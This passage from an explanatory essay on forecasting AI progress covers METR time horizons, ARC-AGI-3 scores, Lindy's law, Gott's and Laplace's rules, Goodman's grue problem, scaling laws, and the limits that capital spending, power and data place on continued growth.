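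Nguyen and Fithian also plotted ability, α, stretched to fit METR's scale. The result almost coincided with METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996. METR's straight-line assumption therefore seems to have produced a good measure of ability, though expressing it in minutes is somewhat misleading. A given rise in α multiplies a system's odds of success on any task by the same factor, so in that sense the published line does show fairly regular improvement. The flat stretch is also unlikely to explain the burst of growth between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that difficulty could level off or rise steeply again for tasks longer than those METR has now.

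A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks, but its chances vary from task to task. On tasks taking 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon also varies greatly with the type of work. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported similar horizons for software and mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that require looking at the screen. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. If horizons for computer use also double every four months, they are about two years behind those for software. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, so the growth rate may generalise better than the length of the horizon.

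AI performance also varies widely within office work. Naam estimates from company data that AI systems complete 80% of tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates of these task lengths based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible assignments, so the gap does not come from counting those as failures. Part of the gap arises because METR timed people who were new to a project, and they can take several times as long as people who know it well.

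OpenAI's own figures are more favourable at lower success rates. iXBT reports that the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring model training, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have assigned different tasks as the agents improved, so these numbers do not measure the agents' ability alone.

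Tasks that require judgement have lagged further. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November 2026 update, and that METR staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work from Epoch. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

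### A score with no past

Forecasters have no trend to extend for tasks that AI systems cannot yet do. A clear recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games, but when the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%.

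The foundation then reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in late July. A forecaster at that point had only this score and one close to zero from March, so a forecast for September depended on the assumed curve. A straight line through the two points gives about 40%, an S-curve with a ceiling of 100% gives about 66%, and an exponential gives about 120%, which is impossible. In early September, the foundation reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The S-curve was close, but with only two points its success could easily be luck.

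GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with different supporting software, which included OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Plotting the higher score instead would make the rise look much steeper, even though the model is the same.

According to the foundation, scores on ARC-AGI-1, an older version of the benchmark, took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, and then OpenAI's o3 reached 76% in December 2024. In March 2026, a forecaster could therefore have expected a sudden rise on the new benchmark too, but would have had to base that expectation on the older one instead of the new one's own history.

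In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that this problem affects AI forecasts in general. He accepts that extrapolation is often better at predicting progress on tasks that systems can already partly do. But forecasters who start from present abilities tend to imagine future AI as a better version of the current kind. In 2013, the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could only follow rules specified by programmers, just as deep learning was making this false. Later in the decade, other economists described AI as a cheap way to make predictions, which fit the image classifiers of the time but not the systems that soon wrote text and computer code. The researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do left out programming, mathematics and answering questions.

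Erdil makes the same criticism of economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started with the roughly 20% of work, measured by wages, that language models could affect, and assumed that automation would pay for itself in 23% of that work. That leaves 4.6% of all work, on which he assumed modest savings. Erdil considers the estimate reasonable for a slightly better language model, but expects most of the economic value of future AI to come from tasks outside the original 20%.

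In all of Erdil's examples, forecasters expected too little progress. People have made the opposite mistake by assuming that success on one task would soon lead to success on a harder one. In 2016, after rapid progress in image recognition, Ford announced that it would mass-produce cars without steering wheels for ride services by 2021, but it did not.

For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil would estimate difficulty from the resources the human brain needs. The main unknown is how much computing power researchers must use to find a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He spreads his uncertainty evenly, on a log scale, from the amount they have already used, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, to an upper limit of 10⁴⁵ based on evolution. If the total rises a thousandfold by 2030, researchers will have covered three of those fifteen powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves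 this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance should be higher because developers have options that evolution lacked. This method does not depend on what current systems can do, but it is very sensitive to the upper limit. Lowering that to 10³⁵ would raise the initial estimate to 60%.

### Which height on the line matters?

People who correctly forecast an AI system's score may still not know what the system will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise this objection in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that extending a long, steady line by a year or two often works reasonably well, but they say nobody knows what height on the line corresponds to a particular ability, such as a given level of chess, or to an AI system that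 could kill everyone.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Researchers can use scaling laws to predict a larger model's perplexity fairly well before they train it. But they can't tell from a forecast that perplexity will fall from 10 to 8 whether the new model will play good chess, so they have to train it to find out.

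METR's time horizon is partly a response to this problem, because "tasks that take a person eight hours" is easier to interpret than a perplexity of 8. It gives a rough idea of which software tasks a system can manage, and a forecaster can compare it with the length of real projects. But benchmark and company data differ enough to change the interpretation. If the horizon doubles every four months, Naam's factor of 33 amounts to about 20 months of progress. Someone who expected serious consequences at a horizon of one month could therefore be wrong about the date by about 20 months, even if they predicted the trend correctly and one month was the right threshold.

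## Can continued AI progress be inferred from its history alone?

Forecasters who extend an AI trend usually know a good deal about the technology, so it is hard to tell how much of their confidence comes from the trend itself. One way to find out is to ignore everything except the length of the record. If a trend has lasted *T* years and a forecaster knows nothing else about it, a simple formula puts the chance that it will end within the next *t* years at

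*t* / (*T* + *t*).

### Lindy's law

The formula is a version of Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as much longer as it has lasted so far. When *t* equals *T*, the formula gives exactly one half, so a trend's median remaining life equals its present age.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recommends Lindy's law as a default for people who don't trust detailed models of AI progress. He asks readers to imagine knowing nothing about geysers and passing two, one that last erupted 100,000 years ago and one that last erupted 10 minutes ago. Under Lindy's law, the first has about a one in 877 million chance of erupting within an hour, and the second has a 60/70, or 86%, chance.

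Alexander dates the current era of AI, in which companies have improved language models largely by scaling them up, to 2019. That makes the trend seven years old, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. A later Astral Codex Ten post applies the same rule to paradigm shifts. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/12, or 25%. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives about the same chance of an advance as important as deep learning within five years. He suspects that new paradigms will come sooner than this because the number of AI researchers is growing so fast, but that argument uses evidence beyond the history alone.

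The 22% is the chance that the trend changes, not that AI stops improving. If progress sped up, that would end the trend too.

Alexander writes that the trend might continue "on average" for another seven years. Seven years is the median remaining duration, and the mean is infinite. Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* that a trend's age can't always equal both. Under the formula, the chance of lasting more than *t* further years is *T*/(*T* + *t*), which falls so slowly that very long durations dominate the mean. Counting every duration above 100 years as 100 gives a seven-year-old trend a mean of 19 years. Raising the limit to 1,000 years gives 35, and each further tenfold increase adds another 16.

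People who want the mean to equal the age need a different curve. Ord considers a family of curves in which the chance of lasting more than *t* further years is

(*T* / (*T* + *t*))^α.

The table applies three of them to a trend that is seven years old.

| α | Median remaining life | Mean remaining life | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 years | 7 years | 40% |
| 1 | 7 years | infinite | 22% |
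| 1/2 | 21 years | infinite | 12% |

An α of 2 gives the law as the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot stated it in 1982, with the mean remaining lifetime equal to the current age. An α of 1 gives Alexander's figures. An α of 1/2 comes from a model by the writer Nassim Taleb, in which a thing's robustness drifts up and down at random until it falls below a minimum. All three values reflect the idea that old things tend to last, but their forecasts for the next two years differ by more than a factor of three.

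### Gott's argument

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the best-known argument for the formula in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Since Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, astronomers have found it useful to assume that our location isn't special, and Gott applied the same assumption to time.

If someone encounters a trend at a random moment in its life, the fraction of its life already past is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend of age *T* will end within *t* years if its total life is shorter than *T* + *t*, so that the fraction already past is greater than *T*/(*T* + *t*). The chance of that is 1 − *T*/(*T* + *t*), which equals *t*/(*T* + *t*).

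Gott had the idea when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969. The Wall was eight years old, and there was a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life. In that case, it would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years, which is between a third of its age and three times its age. It fell 20 years later.

Gott usually gives a 95% range for how much longer a thing will last, from 1/39 of its current age to 39 times that age. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports two large tests. On the day his 1993 paper appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running in New York. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within his limits. Of the 312 national leaders whose time in office he could assess, 295 (94.6%) stayed within the limits.

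These ranges are too wide to be of much practical use. For an AI trend that has lasted seven years, the 95% range for its remaining duration is about two months to 273 years.

The success rate is also a poor measure of the median's accuracy. Ord shows that if, at every point in a thing's existence, people predict that it will last as long again as it already has, half of their predictions will be too low and half too high, whatever the thing is. This is true even of human lives. For someone who dies at 80, the rule predicts 10 more years at age 10, which is 60 too few, and 70 more years at age 70, which is 60 too many.

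*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, a LessWrong post, tested the rule on the wheeled changing huts once used at the seaside, which lasted about 185 years. Doubling the huts' age predicted their total lifespan to within 25% for only about a quarter of that time. But any technology would give the same result, because doubling its age is that accurate only between 37.5% and 62.5% of the way through its lifespan.

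The physicist Carlton Caves objects to the argument itself in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He accepts that a random visitor has an even chance of arriving in the first half of a thing's life. Once the visitor learns its age, however, the forecast depends on how long things that reach that age usually last, which arriving at a random moment does not reveal. If every trend of some kind lasted exactly ten years, a visitor who learned that one was seven years old would know it had three years left, but Gott's formula would give only a 30% chance that it ended within three years.

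In 1999, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were over ten years old. Gott's formula gave each of these a 50% chance of living to twice its age, so Caves offered to bet him $1,000 per dog that it wouldn't, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and all six died before reaching twice their age. Gott replies that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, and that his formula should work for a randomly chosen dog or for all 24. Caves answers that Gott keeps making predictions about individual things whose age he knows. Caves's argument is stronger for AI, because a forecast about AI is also about one trend of known age.

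Caves shows that the formula does hold for a thing of known age if the probability density of total lifespans is inversely proportional to the square of the lifespan. This is a natural assumption for someone who can't identify any typical time scale, and he calls the formula the best bet in that situation.

Ord reaches a similar result without a random visitor. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but the forecaster doesn't know that chance and considers every value from zero up to some maximum equally likely. Each year the trend survives is evidence against the higher values. The forecast eventually approaches Lindy's law, even though the trend's actual chance of ending hasn't changed. This result requires that the forecaster consider chances arbitrarily close to zero possible. If the forecaster is sure that the chance exceeds some minimum, the expected remaining life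 eventually levels off instead of continuing to grow with age.

### When people ask about a trend

Gott would not use his formula at a wedding, because guests are there to see the beginning of a marriage. The timing of questions about AI may not be random either, since many people became interested only after AI systems had become impressive. If the number of people asking grows in proportion to the trend's age, someone who asks is more likely to do so late in its life. By Gott's reasoning, the chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years then rises to 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%.

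People may also discuss a trend because it has lasted a long time. If nobody would have paid attention to the AI trend before it had lasted five years, the random moment has to fall between the fifth year and the trend's end. The age in the formula is then two years instead of seven, which gives the trend a 50% chance of ending within two years.

The Chicago Cubs baseball team shows how badly the formula can do in such a case. In 2008, the Cubs had not won the World Series for a century, and Caves calculated that Gott's formula gave a 50% chance that they would go another 99 years without winning. If each of the 30 major-league clubs had an equal chance every year, the figure would be 3.5%. The Cubs won in 2016. Caves says the forecast was poor because the formula ignores obvious time scales, such as the length of a player's career. But the Cubs were also an unusual choice, since people talked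 about their run without a title largely because it was so long.

The bias can also go the other way. Forecasters may study the growth since reasoning models appeared because it is new, just as wedding guests gather because a marriage is beginning. The formula would then tend to underestimate how much longer the growth will last.

The assumption that forecasters know nothing else is the hardest to defend. Gott's own forecasts for US President Bill Clinton show how much a little knowledge can help. Clinton had been in office for 127 days in May 1993, and Gott gives three 95% ranges for how much longer he would remain there.

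| Information used | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Days already in office | 3 days | 4,953 days |
| Terms of earlier presidents | 72 days | 4,295 days |
| Earlier presidents and constitutional rules | 226 days | 2,796 days |

Clinton left office after another 2,795 days, so all three ranges were correct. The longest term in the first range was more than 1,500 times the shortest, compared with about 12 times in the last. Gott agrees that forecasts based on more data may be more accurate, and recommends his formula mainly for cases where such data do not exist.

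Even without knowing how AI works, we can tell from the trend's exponential growth that the formula can't be right about the distant future. The formula gives a seven-year-old trend a 1 in 11 chance of lasting another 70 years. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the time horizon would double 130 times in that period and grow by a factor of more than 10³⁹. The median forecast of seven more years is less absurd. It would bring 13 doublings, which would turn a horizon of 16 hours into about 65 years of full-time work. But the formula ignores the growth rate, so it would give the same seven years if the horizon doubled every week.

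### The starting date

The formula requires a trend's age, and people can date the current trend in AI from several events. The table gives the formula's results as of late 2026.

| Start of the trend | Age in years | Chance of ending within two years | Chance of lasting ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012: a deep network wins the ImageNet contest | 14 | 12.5% | 58% |
| 2017: the transformer | 9 | 18% | 47% |
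| 2019: Alexander's start of the scaling era | 7 | 22% | 41% |
| April 2024: acceleration in Epoch's index | 2.6 | 43% | 21% |

A forecaster can therefore make an early change look more than three times as likely by picking a later start date. Alexander admits that people date the scaling era to 2019 "sort of arbitrarily".

The dates also belong to different trends. The 2012 date applies to the weaker claim that researchers have kept building better systems, while the April 2024 date applies to a particular rate of growth on Epoch's index. The 2012 date therefore doesn't make a forecast of the 2024 rate more secure.

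### Laplace's rule of succession

Forecasters can also count how often something has happened instead of measuring how long it has lasted. In the early nineteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession says that if an event occurred in *s* of the past *n* years, the chance that it occurs next year is

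(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The rule assumes that the event has the same chance of occurring every year, and that before seeing any data the forecaster considered every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. The 1 and the 2 keep the estimate from reaching 0 when an event has never happened, or 1 when it has always happened.

If learning-based AI since 2012 counts as a single paradigm, there has been no shift in 14 years, and the chance of one next year is 1/16, or about 6%. Alexander's list of landmark discoveries includes three since 2012: the transformer, training on human feedback and training to reason. If each of these counts as a paradigm shift, the chance is 4/16, or 25%. Counting large-scale pre-training as a fourth raises it to 31%.

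| Shifts counted since 2012 | Chance of a shift within one year | Chance of a shift within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 12% |
| 3 | 25% | 43% |
| 4 | 31% | 51% |

The top row almost matches the formula's 12.5% for a 14-year-old trend. Ord notes that the two agree because Laplace's rule for an event that has never happened is a version of Lindy's law that counts separate trials. Counting months instead of years makes little difference, giving a yearly chance of 6.6% with no shifts and 24% with three. Almost all of the disagreement is over what counts as a shift.

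The assumption that the chance of a shift is constant is also doubtful, since far more people work on AI now than in 2012. Even if we could predict a shift, we wouldn't know how it would affect the rate of progress. Reasoning models may well have sped progress up, so a 25% chance of a new paradigm shouldn't be read as the chance that progress will stall.

### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that this dependence on descriptions is a general problem for reasoning from the past. Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if no one examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. The first emerald examined after that date will be green if emeralds continue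 to be green, but blue if they continue to be grue. The past observations fit both predictions equally well.

Goodman pointed out that people who had grown up with "grue", and with a matching word "bleen" for the opposite case, would need a date to define "green", so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to reject it. His own solution was to prefer "entrenched" words, meaning those that people have already used in many successful predictions.

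Trend lines have the same problem. METR's data fit the claim that the time horizon doubles every seven months. They fit just as well the claim that it doubles every seven months until the end of 2026 and every three years after that. Hardly anyone would take the latter seriously without a reason for the change, and Goodman's solution explains why. It is less helpful with ordinary descriptions of AI's history:

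- Learning-based systems have kept improving since 2012, which suggests that they will go on improving.
- METR's doubling time is shorter for models released since 2023 than for all models since 2019, and shorter still for those since 2024, which suggests further acceleration.
- Neural networks have fallen out of favour after each earlier period of enthusiasm, which suggests another slump.

These descriptions are all reasonably accurate, and none uses a strange word like "grue", but they support different forecasts. A forecaster who chooses between them uses knowledge or judgement that the record doesn't contain.

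Choosing a reference class for AI is also difficult. AI belongs to many classes, including technologies that get cheaper, research fields, computer programs and investment booms, and trends change more often in some than in others. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For AI, the narrowest classes have almost no other members, while the broad classes with good statistics contain mostly things like chemicals and metals.

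A forecaster who puts AI among the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts would extend the trend, with a wide range of error. One who looks at the history of neural networks since Rosenblatt's perceptron in 1958 would find two slumps in 68 years. Laplace's rule then gives a 3/70, or 4%, chance of another slump beginning next year. A new slump can't begin during an old one, so if slumps took up roughly half of those years, the chance rises to 3/36, or 8%. The count also includes decades when neural networks had few commercial uses, and the field may now be too different for those decades to matter.

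### Facts that support an induction

The philosopher of science John Norton thinks the search for a universal rule is a mistake. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), he argues that facts about a subject, rather than the form of an argument, justify an induction. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so it is reasonable to infer that all do. Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, but it would be rash to infer this about all wax. The two arguments have the same form, but bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share a melting point, while "wax" covers many different mixtures.

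Norton's view also suggests an answer to Goodman's riddle. Small amounts of elements such as chromium make emeralds green, and their effect doesn't change after a certain date. Someone who knows this can expect future emeralds to be green for a reason that doesn't depend on which words people are used to.

In 1975, Gordon Moore correctly predicted that the number of components per chip would grow more slowly, because he knew that chips had no wasted space left to remove. He could not have learned this from the past trend alone.

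If Norton is right, the question is whether AI progress is more like bismuth or wax, and the length of the trend can't settle it. Norton's *Cosmic Confusions* (2010) argues that ordinary probabilities can't represent a complete lack of evidence, so he would also reject the idea that total ignorance justifies a figure like 22%. A 22% chance of an early end implies a 78% chance of continuation, which is a definite opinion. In Lindy's law, that opinion comes from assuming that we observe the trend at a random point in its life, or that lifespans follow a particular distribution.

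Critics object that people learned facts about elements by induction too, so every induction seems to depend on another. Norton accepts that these facts need support of their own, but denies that the support has to end in a universal rule. The objection is serious for a theory of knowledge but matters less to forecasters, who can learn a lot from facts about chips or geysers without first solving the problem of induction.

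Defenders of Lindy's law can reply that people often have to make a forecast before they understand the process. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that understanding the process is the best way to forecast a trend. But he criticizes people who offer no model of AI progress and still claim that it will soon level off. He asks why, if they treat AI as a black box, they don't start from Lindy's law.

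The reply is strong against an unargued claim that change is imminent. Suppose a sceptic is 80% sure that the trend since 2019 will end within a year. Lindy's law puts the probability at 1/8. To get from 1/8 to 80%, the sceptic needs evidence that is 28 times as likely if the trend will end within a year as if it won't. The factor is 56 if the trend began in 2012, and still about 10 if it began in April 2024. The fact that every exponential trend eventually ends is not such evidence, because it is true whether this one ends in one year or in twenty.

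Alexander makes this demand only of sceptics, but it also applies to confident optimists. By his own default, the trend since 2019 has a 59% chance of ending within ten years. Someone who is 95% sure that it will last longer needs evidence that is about 27 times as likely if they are right as if they are wrong, which is nearly as strong as the evidence the sceptic needs.

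## What evidence besides the history bears on whether AI progress will continue?

Forecasters who know what drives a trend can ask whether the drivers will last. For AI, the main drivers are computing power, data and better methods, all of which cost money. Forecasters can measure how fast these inputs have grown, estimate how much each contributes to progress and look for limits on their growth. They can also look for causes that have barely affected the past data, such as AI systems that do AI research, or decisions by companies and governments to slow that research down.

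### What scaling laws predict

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws for language models. They plotted prediction error against computing power, with log scales on both axes, and found that the error fell along a straight line. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by about 11%. They advised developers with ten times the computing power to make a model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only about 1.8 times as much text.

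Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind found that this advice left models short of text. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28.

Here *L* is the prediction error (the natural logarithm of perplexity), *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, used in training. The 1.69 is an estimate of the lowest error any model could reach, since text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann's team concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in about equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text, and it did better on most tests.

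The table starts with Chinchilla and increases parameters and text equally.

| Computing power | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted error *L* | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 6.5 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 5.9 |

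Every tenfold increase in computing power removes about 29% of the error above the floor, so progress by this measure is regular, but each equal reduction in error takes more computing power than the last. The floor is also uncertain. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed data from the DeepMind paper's graphs, refitted the formula and put the floor at about 1.82. The original formula predicts an error below that for a model trained with 1,000 times Chinchilla's computing power.

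Forecasters can't infer what a model can do from its predicted perplexity alone, and training on human feedback or training to reason can make a model far more useful without lowering its perplexity. Both kinds of training rely on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The best formulas available to outsiders therefore describe pretraining, the part of training that explains the least about recent progress.

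Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) that scaling laws were "mere observations that might not hold forever", like Moore's law. He was right that they aren't laws of nature. Researchers chose the exponents to fit training runs, and the formula doesn't explain why the pattern should continue outside the range they tested.

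Cunningham and colleagues link computing power to ability more directly, using Epoch's capabilities index. Across models, a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with a score about 15 points higher. They also cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. At those rates, extra compute should add about 10 points a year and better algorithms about 7.

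The total of 17 points a year is close to the 15 that Epoch measured after April 2024. But Epoch measured only about 8 points a year before then, when computing power was growing roughly as fast. The split between computing power and algorithms is also approximate, because newer models tend to have both more computing power and better algorithms, and a comparison across models can attribute gains from one to the other. Still, the split gives some idea of what a shortage of computing power would do. If training compute grew by half each year instead of more than quadrupling, its contribution would fall from about 10 points to under 3, and the index would rise by about 10 points a year, provided that algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

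### How long can the inputs keep growing?

The world's supply of AI computing power has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.5-fold a year, their share of that supply has to rise by more than a third annually, and almost fivefold in five years. Companies have some room to increase that share. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. It could have made one run up to ten times as large without buying any chips, but that would have left no computing power to test new ideas.

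Money may run short sooner. After reporting first-quarter results, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to make about $725 billion of capital investments in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their plans at $720–740 billion in October and their third-quarter spending at over $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier.

These firms have so far paid for most of this from the cash their businesses generate. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) reports that they spent $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, almost equal to their operating cash flow of $498 billion. Spending had risen by 93% in a year and cash flow by 24%. The table extends the 77% growth in spending and the 24% growth in cash flow to 2030, after scaling the nine-month cash flow up to a full year.

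| Year | Capital spending at 77% growth | Operating cash at 24% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | $0.66 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | $1.6 trillion |

Spending $7.1 trillion in a year would take more than a fifth of current US GDP, and the four firms would have to find about $5.5 trillion of it outside their current businesses. They are already borrowing. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that they and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also quotes a Bank of America estimate that the big data-centre companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash they bring in.

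Investors have started to object. The four firms lost almost $900 billion in market value after their October results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together fell $45.2 billion short of covering their capital spending in the third quarter, after having $36.4 billion left over a year earlier.

The table is an argument against 77% growth until 2030, but AI progress could continue without growth that fast. Chips keep getting better, so a constant budget buys more computing power every year. AI companies' revenue has also grown about threefold a year, and if that continues, it could pay for much larger data centres. But if spending merely levelled off, the total stock of chips would stop growing exponentially, just as solar capacity would have if annual installations had stayed constant.

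Power and construction impose limits that money can't remove quickly. If the energy chips need per calculation halved every two years, and computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, electricity use would still grow 2.3-fold a year, or about 30-fold over four years. Companies also need data centres to house the chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

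It is harder to tell when developers will run out of data. By the DeepMind formula, a model with 1,000 times Chinchilla's computing power would need 44 trillion tokens, and better chips don't increase the amount people write. But developers can filter text better, pay experts to write examples, or build tasks with answers that a computer can check. The researcher Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues quote, argues that most progress credited to algorithms comes from improvements in data. Filtering old text seems to be a one-time gain, but developers may be able to keep producing new tasks, perhaps with AI's help. Companies publish almost nothing about how much they spend on data, so outsiders can't tell whether data is getting harder to find.

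### The case for a new paradigm

Some researchers think language models will fall short of human abilities however much their developers spend. They disagree about what is missing.

Marcus argues that deep learning recognises patterns and fails when a situation differs too much from its training examples. In *Nautilus*, he described a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road. He wanted hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbols, which a program can manipulate by exact rules, just as the rules of algebra hold for any value of *x*. His best evidence was a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time. A system based entirely on symbols beat the best deep-learning entry by a score of three to one.

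Yann LeCun, who trained the network that read postal codes in 1989, has argued that text contains too little information about the world for AI systems to learn from. He wants systems that learn a model of the world, largely from video and other sensory data, and use it to predict the results of possible actions before choosing one. He has also argued that errors compound when a model produces one token after another. If each step has an independent chance *e* of a fatal mistake, the chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 0.1%, a system completes 1,000 steps only 37% of the time.

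This formula does not set a fixed limit, however. The number of steps a system completes half the time is about 0.69/*e*, so halving the error rate doubles that number. Systems that can notice and correct their mistakes do better still, because a mistake no longer means the task fails. The growth in METR's time horizons suggests that developers have been lowering error rates, improving error correction, or both.

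Ilya Sutskever, one of the three researchers who won the 2012 ImageNet contest, said in late 2024 that pre-training as people knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on. A year later, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling that was giving way to a new age of research. His main concern was that models generalise much worse than people, who can learn to drive or program from far less practice.

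The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that language models get most of their ability from imitating what people have written. People invented science and built civilisations without having such writing to imitate, so he thinks the brain must learn in some way that language models don't. He expects a new, more brain-like paradigm that could need far less computing power than today's models. If he is right, the shift could suddenly speed up progress, and forecasters would see little sign of it beforehand in the record of language models.

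LeCun, Sutskever and Byrnes have doubts about language models, but all three expect the successor to language models to learn from data or experience. Their doubts therefore don't count against the argument that AI progress will continue through learning-based methods. Marcus comes closest to rejecting that argument, but even his hybrid systems would include neural networks.

Many researchers share some of these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report it published in March 2025. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But a person can hold this view and still expect rapid progress, and it is unclear from the question whether methods such as training models to reason count as current approaches.

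### The case that present methods are enough

People who expect present methods to suffice can point out that developers have repeatedly added what critics said was missing. Language models now call calculators, run programs and check proofs with software that follows exact rules. Marcus reasonably counts such combinations as support for his view, since he asked for hybrids. But companies added these tools to language models without starting again, as defenders of the current paradigm also expected.

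The relationship between computing power and ability also offers some support. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as close to a straight line across many orders of magnitude, with computing power on a log scale. In its scenarios for the future, summarised by The Decoder, Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because the curves show no flattening so far. This is a weaker reason, since an S-curve may not visibly flatten until it is close to its ceiling.

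Another argument starts with the brain, which proves that a physical system can do what people do. Erdil estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ in the first thirty years of life. Developers passed 10²⁴ operations in a single training run around 2023. He also thinks that for most tasks they can match the amount of data a person sees. They still lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. The size of the human genome implies that the brain's algorithm could be described in much less than 100 megabytes, which suggests that the missing algorithm could be fairly small. The argument doesn't show whether researchers will find that algorithm by improving language models or by replacing them, so Byrnes could accept most of it.

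Even if researchers have to replace language models, Alexander expects progress to resume quickly at the old rate. But a successor would use the same inputs and so face the same limits on them. If data centres had become too expensive to expand for language models, they would also be too expensive to expand for the successor.

### Did deep learning hit a wall?

Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. He cited studies in which larger models improved little on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. His own example was a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies.

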